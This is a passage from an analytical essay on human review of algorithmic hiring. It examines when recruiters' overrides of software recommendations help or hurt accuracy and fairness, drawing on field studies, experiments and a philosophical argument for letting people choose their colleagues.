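If the 20 overridden recommendations are typical of all 100, six of them were wrong and 14 were right, so overriding them lowers accuracy from 70% to 62%. If 12 of the 20 were wrong, accuracy rises to 74%. Overriding improves accuracy only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. If *w* is the share that were wrong, the number right afterwards is 70 + 20 × (2*w* − 1).

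The first row also illustrates why Recht thinks the contest between rules and people is close to "a rigged game". Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 70 of them will do well. If only the total number of correct predictions counts, it is best to predict success for all 100. A recruiter with only those files cannot tell which 30 will fail, so predicting failure for any 20 applicants will give about 62 correct predictions instead of 70. Recht shows that the same reasoning applies to each group of people with the same recorded data, provided that the future resembles the past. To do better on average than the best possible rule, a person needs information that the rule lacks.

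Overrides break even when half of them correct errors, however accurate the algorithm is. Reaching that share becomes harder as the algorithm improves because there are fewer errors to correct. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, a recruiter who overrides 20 and catches all ten errors also spoils ten correct recommendations, so accuracy stays at 90%. If 95 are right, 20 overrides reduce accuracy to 85% at best.

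Half is the break-even point only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose hiring someone unsuitable costs the employer three times as much as it gains from hiring someone suitable. A recruiter who overrides rejections must then be right three-quarters of the time for the employer to break even.

The practical argument does not establish that selective overrides do harm, because it relies on the algorithm's greater accuracy across all cases. A recruiter who would get only 60 of the 100 cases right alone, compared with the algorithm's 70, could still raise the total to 74 by disagreeing mainly where the algorithm is wrong.

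In their tenth footnote, Bhargava and Assadi consider an employer that checks an algorithm's predictions against the employer's own assessment of each candidate. They reply that an algorithm's advice "generally cannot be taken a la carte". Following a rule in some cases and departing from it in others, they argue, produces significantly worse results overall, even when the person feels strongly that a case is exceptional. They rely chiefly on *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, in which the philosophers Bishop and Trout hold that statistical rules are at least as reliable as experts with the same evidence, and typically more so. Bhargava and Assadi grant the case for algorithms because they want to defend interviews on grounds that do not depend on prediction.

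They write "generally" in their footnote, so they are describing a tendency. In terms of the table, they are claiming that people's overrides usually fall below the break-even point. That is plausible given how poorly experts do when they depart from their own usual weights, but it may be true of only some reviewers.

### Managers who overruled a job test

The best evidence about overrides in actual hiring comes from Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), a study of 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The 445 HR managers in the study saw the ratings but could still hire the people they preferred. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms spent weeks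 training each hire and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations with and without it. Testing increased the time employees stayed in the job by 0.23 log points, or just over 25%, even though managers could ignore the result.

Managers often made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants and vacancies, and the rate varied considerably between managers at the same location. This supports the premise that people given discretion use it selectively.

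A high exception rate could be a sign of either knowledge or bias, and Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to separate the two. A manager's satisfaction with a hire is

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby, and *k* is the weight that the manager gives to it. The manager also has a private and imperfect impression of *a*. Managers make more exceptions if their private impressions are accurate, and also if *k* is high. But accurate impressions lead to better hires, whereas a high *k* leads to worse ones. If the managers who make the most exceptions hire worse people, then bias or error must be part of the explanation.

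Hoffman and colleagues found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, and that difference was statistically uncertain. The output data, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no evidence that managers had sacrificed length of stay to get more productive workers.

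Nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so these are correlations. The data also omit job offers, so if every green applicant declined and the manager then hired a yellow one, that counts as an exception even though the manager followed the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. The jobs involved one simple task and no teamwork, and the HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. A manager's impressions may be more useful in hiring for skilled work.

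For these firms, the evidence supports the claim that frequent selective overrides lower accuracy, but not the conclusion that overrides defeat the purpose of the test. At a location with an average exception rate, testing increased how long hires stayed by 0.23 log points. The gain was 0.14 smaller for each standard deviation above that rate, so a location one standard deviation above it still gained 0.09, or about 9%. If the relationship is linear, the benefit disappears only at about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Overrides therefore removed part of the advantage at most locations and all of it at very few. Since none of the firms made managers follow the test, the study cannot show whether banning exceptions would work better than limiting their number, an option Hoffman and colleagues mention.

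A recruiter can make hiring decisions more accurate but less consistent. Even one who raises accuracy from 70 to 74 per cent may reject one of two applicants with identical files. If the reason is a verified fact missing from that applicant's file, such as a suspended licence, the two cases were different. If the recruiter was merely in a bad mood, the employer has lost some of the consistency it bought the algorithm to provide.

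### The reviewer's dilemma

A critic of human review can also make an argument that does not depend on the evidence. If reviewers never change the algorithm's results, the employer is paying for hours of reading that have no effect, but if they do change them, they bring back the discretion that the employer bought the algorithm to remove.

One reply is that a reviewer can be useful without changing anything, because the prospect of review affects how other people behave. A ticket inspector who finds no fare dodgers may be the reason everyone bought a ticket. An HR analyst who knows that a colleague will read a sample of the rejected files has a reason to test the cut-off before using it. Deterrence works only if the reviewer would reject a bad result and the people who build or configure the tool would face consequences. One recruiter's disapproval is unlikely to worry a vendor with thousands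 of customers. A recruiter who sees only the top 100 of 1,000 applicants gives nobody a reason to worry about errors among the other 900.

The reviewer may instead correct rare errors. Someone who overrides three recommendations out of 100 and is right about all three raises accuracy from 70 to 73 percent, while someone who is wrong about all three lowers it to 67 percent. The risk is small because the overrides are few. Such correction works best for mistakes a person can verify without predicting anyone's performance, such as a misread date or a qualification field that still contains placeholder text. The reviewer must see the affected files and stay alert through many correct ones, which is difficult. Recht lists decision fatigue and the erosion of expertise among the drawbacks of using algorithms to support decisions.

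Private information is a broader justification for overriding the algorithm. A manager may know that the team has just lost its only Danish speaker, or may have worked with the applicant before. Such knowledge helps if it bears on the job, is missing from the algorithm's data and is reliable enough to outweigh the recommendation. But in many of the studies that Kuncel and colleagues collected, experts had more information than the formula and still predicted less well. Bhargava and Assadi cite a large study from 1947 in which predictions from test scores and an interview were 30% worse than predictions from test scores alone. Hoffman and colleagues, however, cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals detected quality that CVs and other measurable information did not capture.

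An employer can partly check whether its managers have useful private information by recording each override and tracking how the people hired as a result perform. It will learn less about overrides that rejected a recommended applicant. If the information proves useful, the employer can add the manager's rating to the formula with a fixed weight, which avoids case-by-case overrides.

The dilemma therefore fails as a general argument. A reviewer who does not intervene can still have a deterrent effect. One who does intervene brings discretion back, but the amount of discretion and how well the reviewer uses it can vary. The argument does succeed against a common arrangement in which a recruiter overrides the algorithm freely on general impressions and nobody records the results.

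### Whether requiring a check is a concession

Whether requiring a human check means conceding that the algorithm isn't objective depends on what "objective" means. If it means procedural consistency, requiring a check is no such concession. A calculator gives the same answer every time, but an accountant still checks that the right figures were entered.

If it means predictive validity, an employer that keeps the check does admit that the algorithm can be wrong, but the evidence already shows this. A correlation of .44 with job performance leaves about four-fifths of the variation in performance unexplained. An employer can believe that its algorithm predicts better than any recruiter and still expect it to be wrong about many applicants. The admission is a problem only for a vendor that promised more, as MultiCo's did.

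Longino's standard of objectivity includes openness to criticism. By that standard, a score is more objective after somebody has had a real opportunity to challenge it than when nobody may question it, so the argument has the effect of human intervention backwards. Similarly, a company that has its accounts audited is not admitting that they are false, and the audit gives readers more reason to trust them.

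A defender of the concession argument could reply that it seems odd to give recruiters the last word if they predict performance less well than the algorithm. But checking a result takes different skills from producing it. A recruiter who is poor at predicting performance can still notice that the program has misclassified a career break as a dismissal. The reply does have some force against recruiters who simply make their own predictions and substitute them for the algorithm's.

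Openness to criticism therefore justifies only some kinds of human intervention. The reviewer needs to give a reason that others can examine, and somebody must be able to challenge the override as well as the score. A recruiter who changes a score without explanation makes the decision harder to criticise, because nobody can retrace the recruiter's reasoning to check it. If the same error affects many applicants, the employer should also correct the rule, since each override helps only one applicant.

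## What happens when recruiters decide with AI recommendations

Hoffman and colleagues could only observe managers who chose for themselves how often to overrule a job test. Researchers have since run experiments that control what the software recommends, and one recruitment company's records allow its recruiters' choices to be compared with its software's over more than two years. Some of these studies measure whether employers hire better people, some measure whether men and women or different ethnic groups do equally well, and others measure whether applicants will tolerate the process. A hiring process can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

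### Recruiters and a recommender at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers studied gender balance at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, where recruiters can check or skip a list of 100 recommended CVs before searching for candidates themselves. Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 jobs and checked it for 37,070. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. If candidates had not stated their gender, Kaya and Bogers inferred it from their first names.

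Kaya and Bogers measure fairness by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. If recruiters contact eight in every 1,000 women and ten in every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. To assess the software alone, they worked out what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the highest-ranked candidates for each job, in the same number as the recruiter did.

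| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all their contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The strongest evidence comes from the jobs for which recruiters checked the list. The recruiters' choices gave a ratio of 0.854, considerably more balanced than the 0.710 that automatic contact would have given. Both figures cover the same vacancies and the same number of candidates per vacancy, so differences between jobs cannot explain the gap.

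It is less certain that the software helped the recruiters. The ratio was 0.041 higher when they checked the list than when they skipped it. (Kaya and Bogers give 0.063 in their text, but that figure matches the comparison between searches made after checking the list and searches made after skipping it.) However, recruiters chose which lists to check, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The ratio also counts every CV online, whatever the person's occupation, so a recruiter who fills vacancies for electricians will get a low ratio even if they treat everyone fairly. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs like that, the jobs could account for the whole 0.041 difference.

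When Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within 87 job categories, women had the higher contact rate in only 13. Men did better even in childcare, where women hold 64% of the CVs, while women did better in executive management, where men hold 75%. These figures do not account for individual qualifications. There were no hiring records, so candidates' replies are the closest available measure of match quality. More balanced lists drew very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067), so there is no sign that balance made the matches worse, but 71% of candidates never replied. Kaya also works for Jobindex, although not all the results favour its software.

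It is unclear how recruiters correct a gender imbalance when they cannot see gender. The ratio rose as they paid closer attention, from 0.734 for CVs that appeared on their screens to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think deliberation makes choices fairer. They also suspect the ratio fluctuates from month to month because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody varied the recruiters' time to test them. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation, whereas the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study differed widely in how often they overruled the job test.

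### When the recommendations favour one race

Jobindex's recruiters corrected part of the software's imbalance, but participants in an online experiment on choosing between CVs mostly copied the imbalance in the AI's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who each had four minutes per vacancy to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. All the candidates were men, and four of the five were equally well qualified. Two of these four had names and club memberships that suggested they were white, and the other two had ones that suggested they were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Every remaining answer therefore favoured one group by two to one, and people with no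 racial preference would favour each group about half the time.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. To set a realistic level of bias, they measured how strongly three large language models favoured white candidates when matching CVs to job descriptions. They also tested the reverse bias and extreme versions in which the AI recommended candidates from only one group. The table gives the estimated share of answers that favoured white candidates.

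| Recommended candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

At the realistic levels of bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the software's. For example, when the software favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time.

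Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. These results look like an extreme case of it, but the participants may have been less gullible than the design makes them seem. The four candidates were equally good, so following the software did not lead to a worse choice, and a sensible person might use whatever advice is available to break a tie. The experiment cannot show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because the software recommended someone else.

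A recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time and sees that the software has recommended two well-qualified white men has no reason to object. Bias in the software's recommendations becomes visible only when someone adds them up across many vacancies, and a recruiter who carefully judges each file on its merits may never do that.

Participants who distrusted the recommendations could still be influenced by them. Those who rated them as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though many participants had only a little. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers often use in bias training. Their choices shifted by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the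 comparisons between particular groups was statistically significant.

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers' Brookings article on the experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. The results support this when candidates are closely matched and the reviewer has little time, as in much of CV screening. Jobindex's recruiters had an important advantage over the participants because they could leave the software's list and search for other people.

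### Professionals who ignored good advice

Other people are reluctant to use an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found both algorithm aversion and the opposite tendency in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

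Members of the public first did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The HR professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose which of each pair to "hire", knowing their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had got right. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. The bankers made similar choices about whom to trust with a loan. A third of the professionals decided unaided. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" model that used all six facts, and the rest from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. Both models were random forests, which combine the results of many simple decision trees and are an older kind of scoring tool than language models.

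Although the researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, participants followed it as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either model much. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but participants with advice earned no more than those without it.

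Overriding recommendations this often can remove almost all the benefit of good advice. If an algorithm is right in 70 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides it in 45 of the 100, chosen at random, about 52 decisions will be correct, barely better than tossing a coin.

The models influenced participants only slightly, but enough to change which group benefited. Unaided participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, which favoured men, participants discriminated against women instead.

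Before making any choices, participants stated what kind of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices equally strongly whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none. If an employer removes nationality from its software, reviewers who care about nationality will bring it back through their overrides. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

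Adding up numbers is not much like a real job. The experiment may also overstate how much ignoring the advice worsened decisions, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants that the professionals later judged and did not test the models on a separate group. The results may not apply to newer software, either. These models used plus and minus signs to explain their grades, whereas a language model can write a persuasive paragraph about why a candidate deserves an interview.

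Wilson and colleagues' participants may have followed the software more closely because they had little else to distinguish the candidates by, while the professionals had opinions about age, income and education. Employers need reviewers who follow good advice more often than bad, but people do not automatically do this. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If he is right, employers that improve their software may have to work harder to keep reviewers alert.

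### Who gets onto the shortlist

An employer can also try to influence reviewers by changing which candidates they see. Kaya and Bogers recount a 2019 experiment by Andi Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists that software had balanced by gender. Balancing the lists reduced bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people strongly preferred one gender. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), a later paper in the same line of research, treated the software and the person who accepts or rejects its recommendations as one "hybrid" system. This makes sense because both the list and the person's preferences affect who gets chosen.

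*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortlists that recruiters and software would draw up from the same applicants. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial tool each scored 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool analysed only transcripts. The tool combines RoBERTa, an older language model that analyses text but does not converse, with a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Recruiters did not see the tool's scores, so the study does not show how the scores would have affected their decisions.

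| Share of group | All who completed the interview | Recruiters' top quarter | Tool's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented racial minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

Avery and colleagues conclude that AI may promote more diverse shortlists. The tool chose more women and more members of racial minorities than the recruiters did, but the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the make-up of the applicants. By these figures, the recruiters satisfied the four-fifths rule, selecting women at about 85% of the rate for men. The tool failed it, selecting men at about 64% of the rate for women. Whether that is unfair to men depends on whether the women gave better interviews.

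To compare the accuracy of the tool's and the recruiters' scores, Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants whom the tool scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the difference associated with the tool's score was 6.8 points and that for the recruiters' fell to 0.9, so the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the tool's. The tool predicted about equally well for men and women, though this would also be true if it scored every woman slightly too high.

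These results favour the tool, but not overwhelmingly. Its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and when the researchers used both scores together, the gap between them was only marginally significant. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the platform that supplied the tool, so some applicants may have succeeded or failed elsewhere because another employer relied on similar scores. In that case, the tool's apparent accuracy would partly reflect its own influence on hiring.

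The recruiters' scores were inconsistent in some of the ways that earlier research on holistic judgement would suggest. Their ratings of the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their ratings of each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the tool, as if they had formed an early impression and stuck to it. Their scores predicted less well later in the day. They also gave so many applicants the same mark that their cut-offs for the top tenth and the top quarter coincided. Showing recruiters the tool's score first might reduce these problems, or it might give them a different first impression to stick to.

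### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Software can also collect the information and leave the judgement to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm. Either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test. The vacancies were for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

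*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. Of these, 53,660 went directly to either an AI or a human interviewer, and the main results compare those two groups. The other 13,396 applicants could choose their type of interviewer.

AI-led interviews did better than human-led ones, which professional recruiters had not expected. The study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still there after 30 days. These are relative increases among all applicants, so they do not mean that each new employee was 17% more likely to stay. For example, if 100 people started work after human interviews and 80 remained after a month, the AI interviews would lead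 to 118 starting and about 94 remaining. The firm would keep more employees because more started, while the share who stayed would be roughly 80% in both cases.

One explanation is that recruiters had previously turned down suitable people because they learned too little from the interviews. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* supports this with an analysis of the transcripts. The AI interviews were more structured and consistent but still responded to individual applicants, and this was associated with more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters might instead have become more lenient, but then more of the extra hires would probably have left early or lost their jobs. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a discussion of the study, reports no significant difference in dismissals. However, many unsuitable employees last longer than thirty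 days.

The experiment shows that the same kind of human decision can work better when software gathers the information more consistently. It does not show whether people should make the final decision, because they made it in every group. The time savings were also smaller than they might seem. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

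*Better Together* (2025) describes two further experiments, on technical hiring. Finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. The reports helped most with junior candidates, whose CVs contain little information. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of adding an interview, so a short interview with a person might have produced some of the same gain.

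### Applicants who leave and applicants who choose the AI

Avery and colleagues also randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps and measured how many completed them, before anyone scored the applicants. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part, although that group had only 94 people. Of those asked to record answers alone for later assessment, 40% finished.

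The recorded interview put off strong applicants as well. Among those in the top quarter by CV score, the corresponding figures were 89%, 70% and 40%. Women were as likely as men to confirm their interest but about five percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview.

Most of this loss came from the recording rather than the prospect of AI assessment. Applicants whom the researchers told to expect AI evaluation finished about three percentage points less often than those told to expect human evaluation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio reduced completion by six points. In a separate survey, people with suitable skills expected more competition and thought the process less fair when the interview was recorded.

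Jabarian and Henkel's applicants seem much more comfortable with software. Nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI interviewer, eWeek reports. They probably did so because they could get an AI interview sooner. They rated the voice agent as less natural than a person, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, but overall they rated the AI and human interviews similarly and were about as likely to accept an offer. Their choice shows that many people will accept an AI interviewer for a call-centre job if it is quicker, but not that they would want software to decide whether they got the job, because they were never offered that option.

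The voice agent also replied to what applicants said, unlike a recorded interview. Greenhouse's figure that 38% of candidates had walked away from a job because of an AI interview concerns whether to continue at all, not which of two interviewers to choose. It is therefore compatible with four in five choosing the AI once they had decided to go ahead.

An employer that adopts recorded interviews and the scoring tool from Avery and colleagues' study may get more accurate scores and more women on its shortlist. It will also lose about half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued, including a slightly larger share of the women than of the men. A recruiter who reviews the scores can't correct this, because the applicants who left were never scored.

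## Choosing one's colleagues as a reason to keep people deciding

The recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study added almost nothing to the accuracy of the tool's scores. If hiring software keeps improving, the instrumental case for recruiters may eventually disappear for many jobs. Two arguments for human decision-making would apply even if an algorithm predicted every applicant's performance perfectly. One starts from the value of choosing one's colleagues, and the other from the relationship between an employer and its applicants.

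### The interview puzzle

Most employers would say that they interview applicants to find out who will do the job well and fit in. Bhargava and Assadi call this the traditional view of interviewing and argue that, if prediction were the only purpose, it would be hard to explain why employers still pay for interviews. American employers spend about $4,000 on filling an ordinary post and $15,000 on an executive one, and a substantial part of that goes on interviews. Yet interviewers predict performance badly, and in several fields algorithms already do at least as well. A 1987 study they cite compared medical students whom a school had accepted at once with others it had first rejected. The admissions committee's preferences from interviews accounted for 72% of the difference between the groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in clinical performance or drop-out rates.

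The puzzle is less serious for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer marks each answer against fixed criteria. Bhargava and Assadi themselves cite an average validity of about .51 for these, compared with .38 for unstructured interviews. They reply that few employers use structured interviews, that many of these drift into ordinary conversation, and that bias can enter when somebody writes the questions. An employer could correct most of these faults, so interviews may predict better than the puzzle suggests. But this does not affect their main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

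1. If interviews serve only to predict performance and fit, employers have no good reason to keep them once a cheaper method predicts at least as well.
2. Interviewers predict poorly, and algorithms are such a method or will become one.
3. However, choosing the people one works with also has value that does not depend on predicting well.
4. An employer that leaves the choice to an algorithm risks losing this value, however accurate the algorithm is.
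5. Therefore, there is a moral reason to keep people choosing, although other reasons can outweigh it.

Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it counts in favour of something without settling the matter.

Bhargava and Assadi mostly write about interviews, but the third and fourth premises apply to any human choice. They accept that a manager who chooses from work samples or test results gets the same value as one who interviews. By that reasoning, the value of choice gives employers no reason to avoid the arrangement in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, where AI conducted interviews and people made the decisions.

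### What a choice can be worth

The third premise relies on the work of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asked why people want what happens in their lives to depend on their own choices. He described three kinds of value a choice can have.

A choice has instrumental value if it makes the chooser more likely to get what they want. A restaurant owner is more likely to get food she likes if she picks the head chef herself than if a stranger does. On the traditional view, this is the only value a choice has, and it disappears if an algorithm can predict the owner's satisfaction better than she can.

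A choice has representative value when the meaning of its outcome depends on who made it. Bhargava and Assadi give the example of a present for one's partner. The partner might choose something more suitable, but then the present would no longer express the giver's feelings. Hiring can work the same way. When the two founders of a design studio choose their first employee, their choice reflects their taste and their idea of what the studio should become.

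Symbolic value concerns the chooser's standing. It would be demeaning for an adult to have their bedtime set by someone else, even a sleep specialist who knew best, because adults normally decide this for themselves. Suppose lecturers at a university choose their new colleagues, but the university then hands one department's appointments to an algorithm. That department's lecturers could reasonably conclude that the university thinks less of them than of the others.

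If software predicted perfectly whom the studio's founders would choose and hired that person for them, they would get the same employee and lose no instrumental value. On Bhargava and Assadi's account, they would still lose representative value, because they would not have made the choice themselves. This is plausible for a studio with two founders but less so for a company that takes on 300 warehouse workers every autumn, since hardly anyone would see that workforce as an expression of somebody's judgement.

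Bhargava and Assadi deny that another choice, such as the choice to use an algorithm, can replace the value of choosing one's colleagues. This seems too strict for an employer that sets the algorithm's criteria in detail. A founder who gives every rower ten extra points has expressed his taste. However, he has chosen a type of colleague rather than a particular person, and that difference matters more in a team of three than in a workforce of thousands.

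### Friends, head-hunters and pilots

Bhargava and Assadi discuss several cases that seem to count against their account. In one, taken from Scanlon, a close friend applies for a job at one's organisation. One may then want somebody else to decide, because any decision one made would seem to show how one weighs merit against loyalty. In this case, the fact that choices reflect the chooser is a reason to let someone else choose.

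Employers that use outside head-hunters are a harder case. Bhargava and Assadi accept that an employer that defers to a head-hunting firm loses the same value as one that defers to an algorithm. An employer can take advice from either and still choose for itself, although they think employers are more likely to defer to an algorithm because its workings are often opaque. This position is consistent, but it means their argument depends on whether members of the organisation choose, not just on whether a human does. A head-hunter may read every application with care, and yet the head-hunter's choice does nothing to preserve the value they describe. A rule that merely required a human somewhere in the process would often fail to protect that value.

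In some jobs, mistakes have very serious consequences. If an algorithm selects airline pilots more reliably than people do, Bhargava and Assadi accept that the airline may have to use it, though they think something of value may still be lost. They do not say how large the gain in accuracy has to be. Suppose a manager's choices work out six times in ten and an algorithm's seven times in ten. A small team that hires one person a year and lets its manager choose will make about one more bad appointment per decade, which its members might reasonably accept. At the same rates, an airline that hires 200 pilots a year would take on 20 more unsuitable pilots every year. Most jobs fall between these two, and people who agree about the value of choice can still disagree about whether an algorithm should make the decision.

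The drawbacks of human choice also grow as algorithms improve. Bhargava and Assadi claim that employers should not replace interviews entirely, however sophisticated algorithms become. Their argument supports the claim that there will always be a reason to keep human choice, at least where the choice has such value, but it does not show that this reason will continue to outweigh the drawbacks.

As a compromise, Bhargava and Assadi suggest that an algorithm could do the initial screening and a member of the organisation could make the final choice, although they warn that an algorithm's benefits shrink when people follow it selectively. For the vacancy with 1,000 applicants, this would justify letting the manager choose among the finalists. It would give much less support to having a recruiter review the top 100, especially if that recruiter will never work with the person hired. Bhargava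 and Assadi take no position on whether a longer list of candidates makes a choice more valuable, so an employer could let software reduce 1,000 applicants to two and still claim to have preserved the value they want to protect.

Many employees never take part in hiring, and they do not seem to find this humiliating. Bhargava and Assadi reply that symbolic value depends on what people in a given workplace or profession normally expect to decide. It may be considerable in a university department and close to zero in a call centre. They regard this dependence on context as an advantage of their account, but it also means that the value can disappear. If most employers let software choose, employees will stop expecting to have a say, and lacking one will no longer reflect badly on them. Symbolic value is therefore a reason not to exclude people from a choice that others like them still make,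 but a weak reason to preserve the custom of employees helping to choose their colleagues.

Representative value does not depend on custom in this way, but it does require some connection between the chooser and the person chosen. The HR managers who overruled the job test in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally did not supervise the people they hired. Bhargava and Assadi point out that HR staff are usually employees of the organisation too, and that future managers and teammates often interview the finalists. The second point is stronger, because sharing an employer with thousands of strangers gives an HR manager little personal stake in who they are.

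### The employer's choice and the applicant's loss

Only the people who choose their colleagues get this value, while applicants bear part of the loss. Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies the applicant who would do a job best, but the manager hires somebody whose company he enjoyed. The manager gets a colleague he chose, but the better applicant loses a salary and gets nothing in return.

Scanlon's examples mostly avoid this difficulty because they concern the chooser's own life. A person who picks a bad bedtime is tired the next day, but nobody else loses a livelihood. Friendship is a closer comparison. People may choose their friends for almost any reason, and those they pass over have no complaint. But jobs provide income and status and, unlike with friendship, the law restricts the reasons for which employers may reject people.

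A defender could answer that being the best applicant does not give anyone a right to the job. Employers already reject good applicants for reasons such as a hiring freeze, and a manager's reasonable preference between two able people may be no worse a reason. Applicants also have to choose an employer, and Bhargava and Assadi note that an interview can tell them about their prospective colleagues and the workplace culture, and that hiring by algorithm may leave them with less of this information. The information is useful to applicants, but an employer could provide most of it by inviting successful applicants to visit before they accept.

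The objection exposes a gap between the third premise and the conclusion, though it does not show that choosing one's colleagues is worthless. Having reason to want a choice does not by itself give managers a moral claim to make it at other people's expense. The gap is small when several applicants would do about equally well, since the manager's preference then leaves the applicants as a group no worse off. It is much larger when the manager passes over someone who is clearly better.

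In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet*, Bhargava says that removing all the bad outcomes of AI would not settle what policymakers should permit managers to do. His argument gives policymakers a reason to let managers choose their colleagues, but less reason to make them choose, since people can normally decline a benefit that exists for their own sake. A law requiring human involvement would need support from the interests of applicants, or of employees whose employer has shut them out of the decision.

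### When a choice expresses prejudice

In *The value of human choice in HR decisions* (2023), a university summary of the research, Bhargava counts choices about whom "to work with or not work with" among those that create value. The words "or not work with" are troubling. If a choice has value because it expresses the chooser's attitudes, a manager who prefers people of his own sex and background seems to create that value by hiring them.

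Bhargava and Assadi cite a 2012 study by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that employers at elite professional services firms often looked for people with leisure pursuits and experiences similar to their own. In Hoffman and colleagues' model of hiring, a manager who gives weight to a shared hobby is biased, but on the value of choice account, that preference might help make the choice the manager's own.

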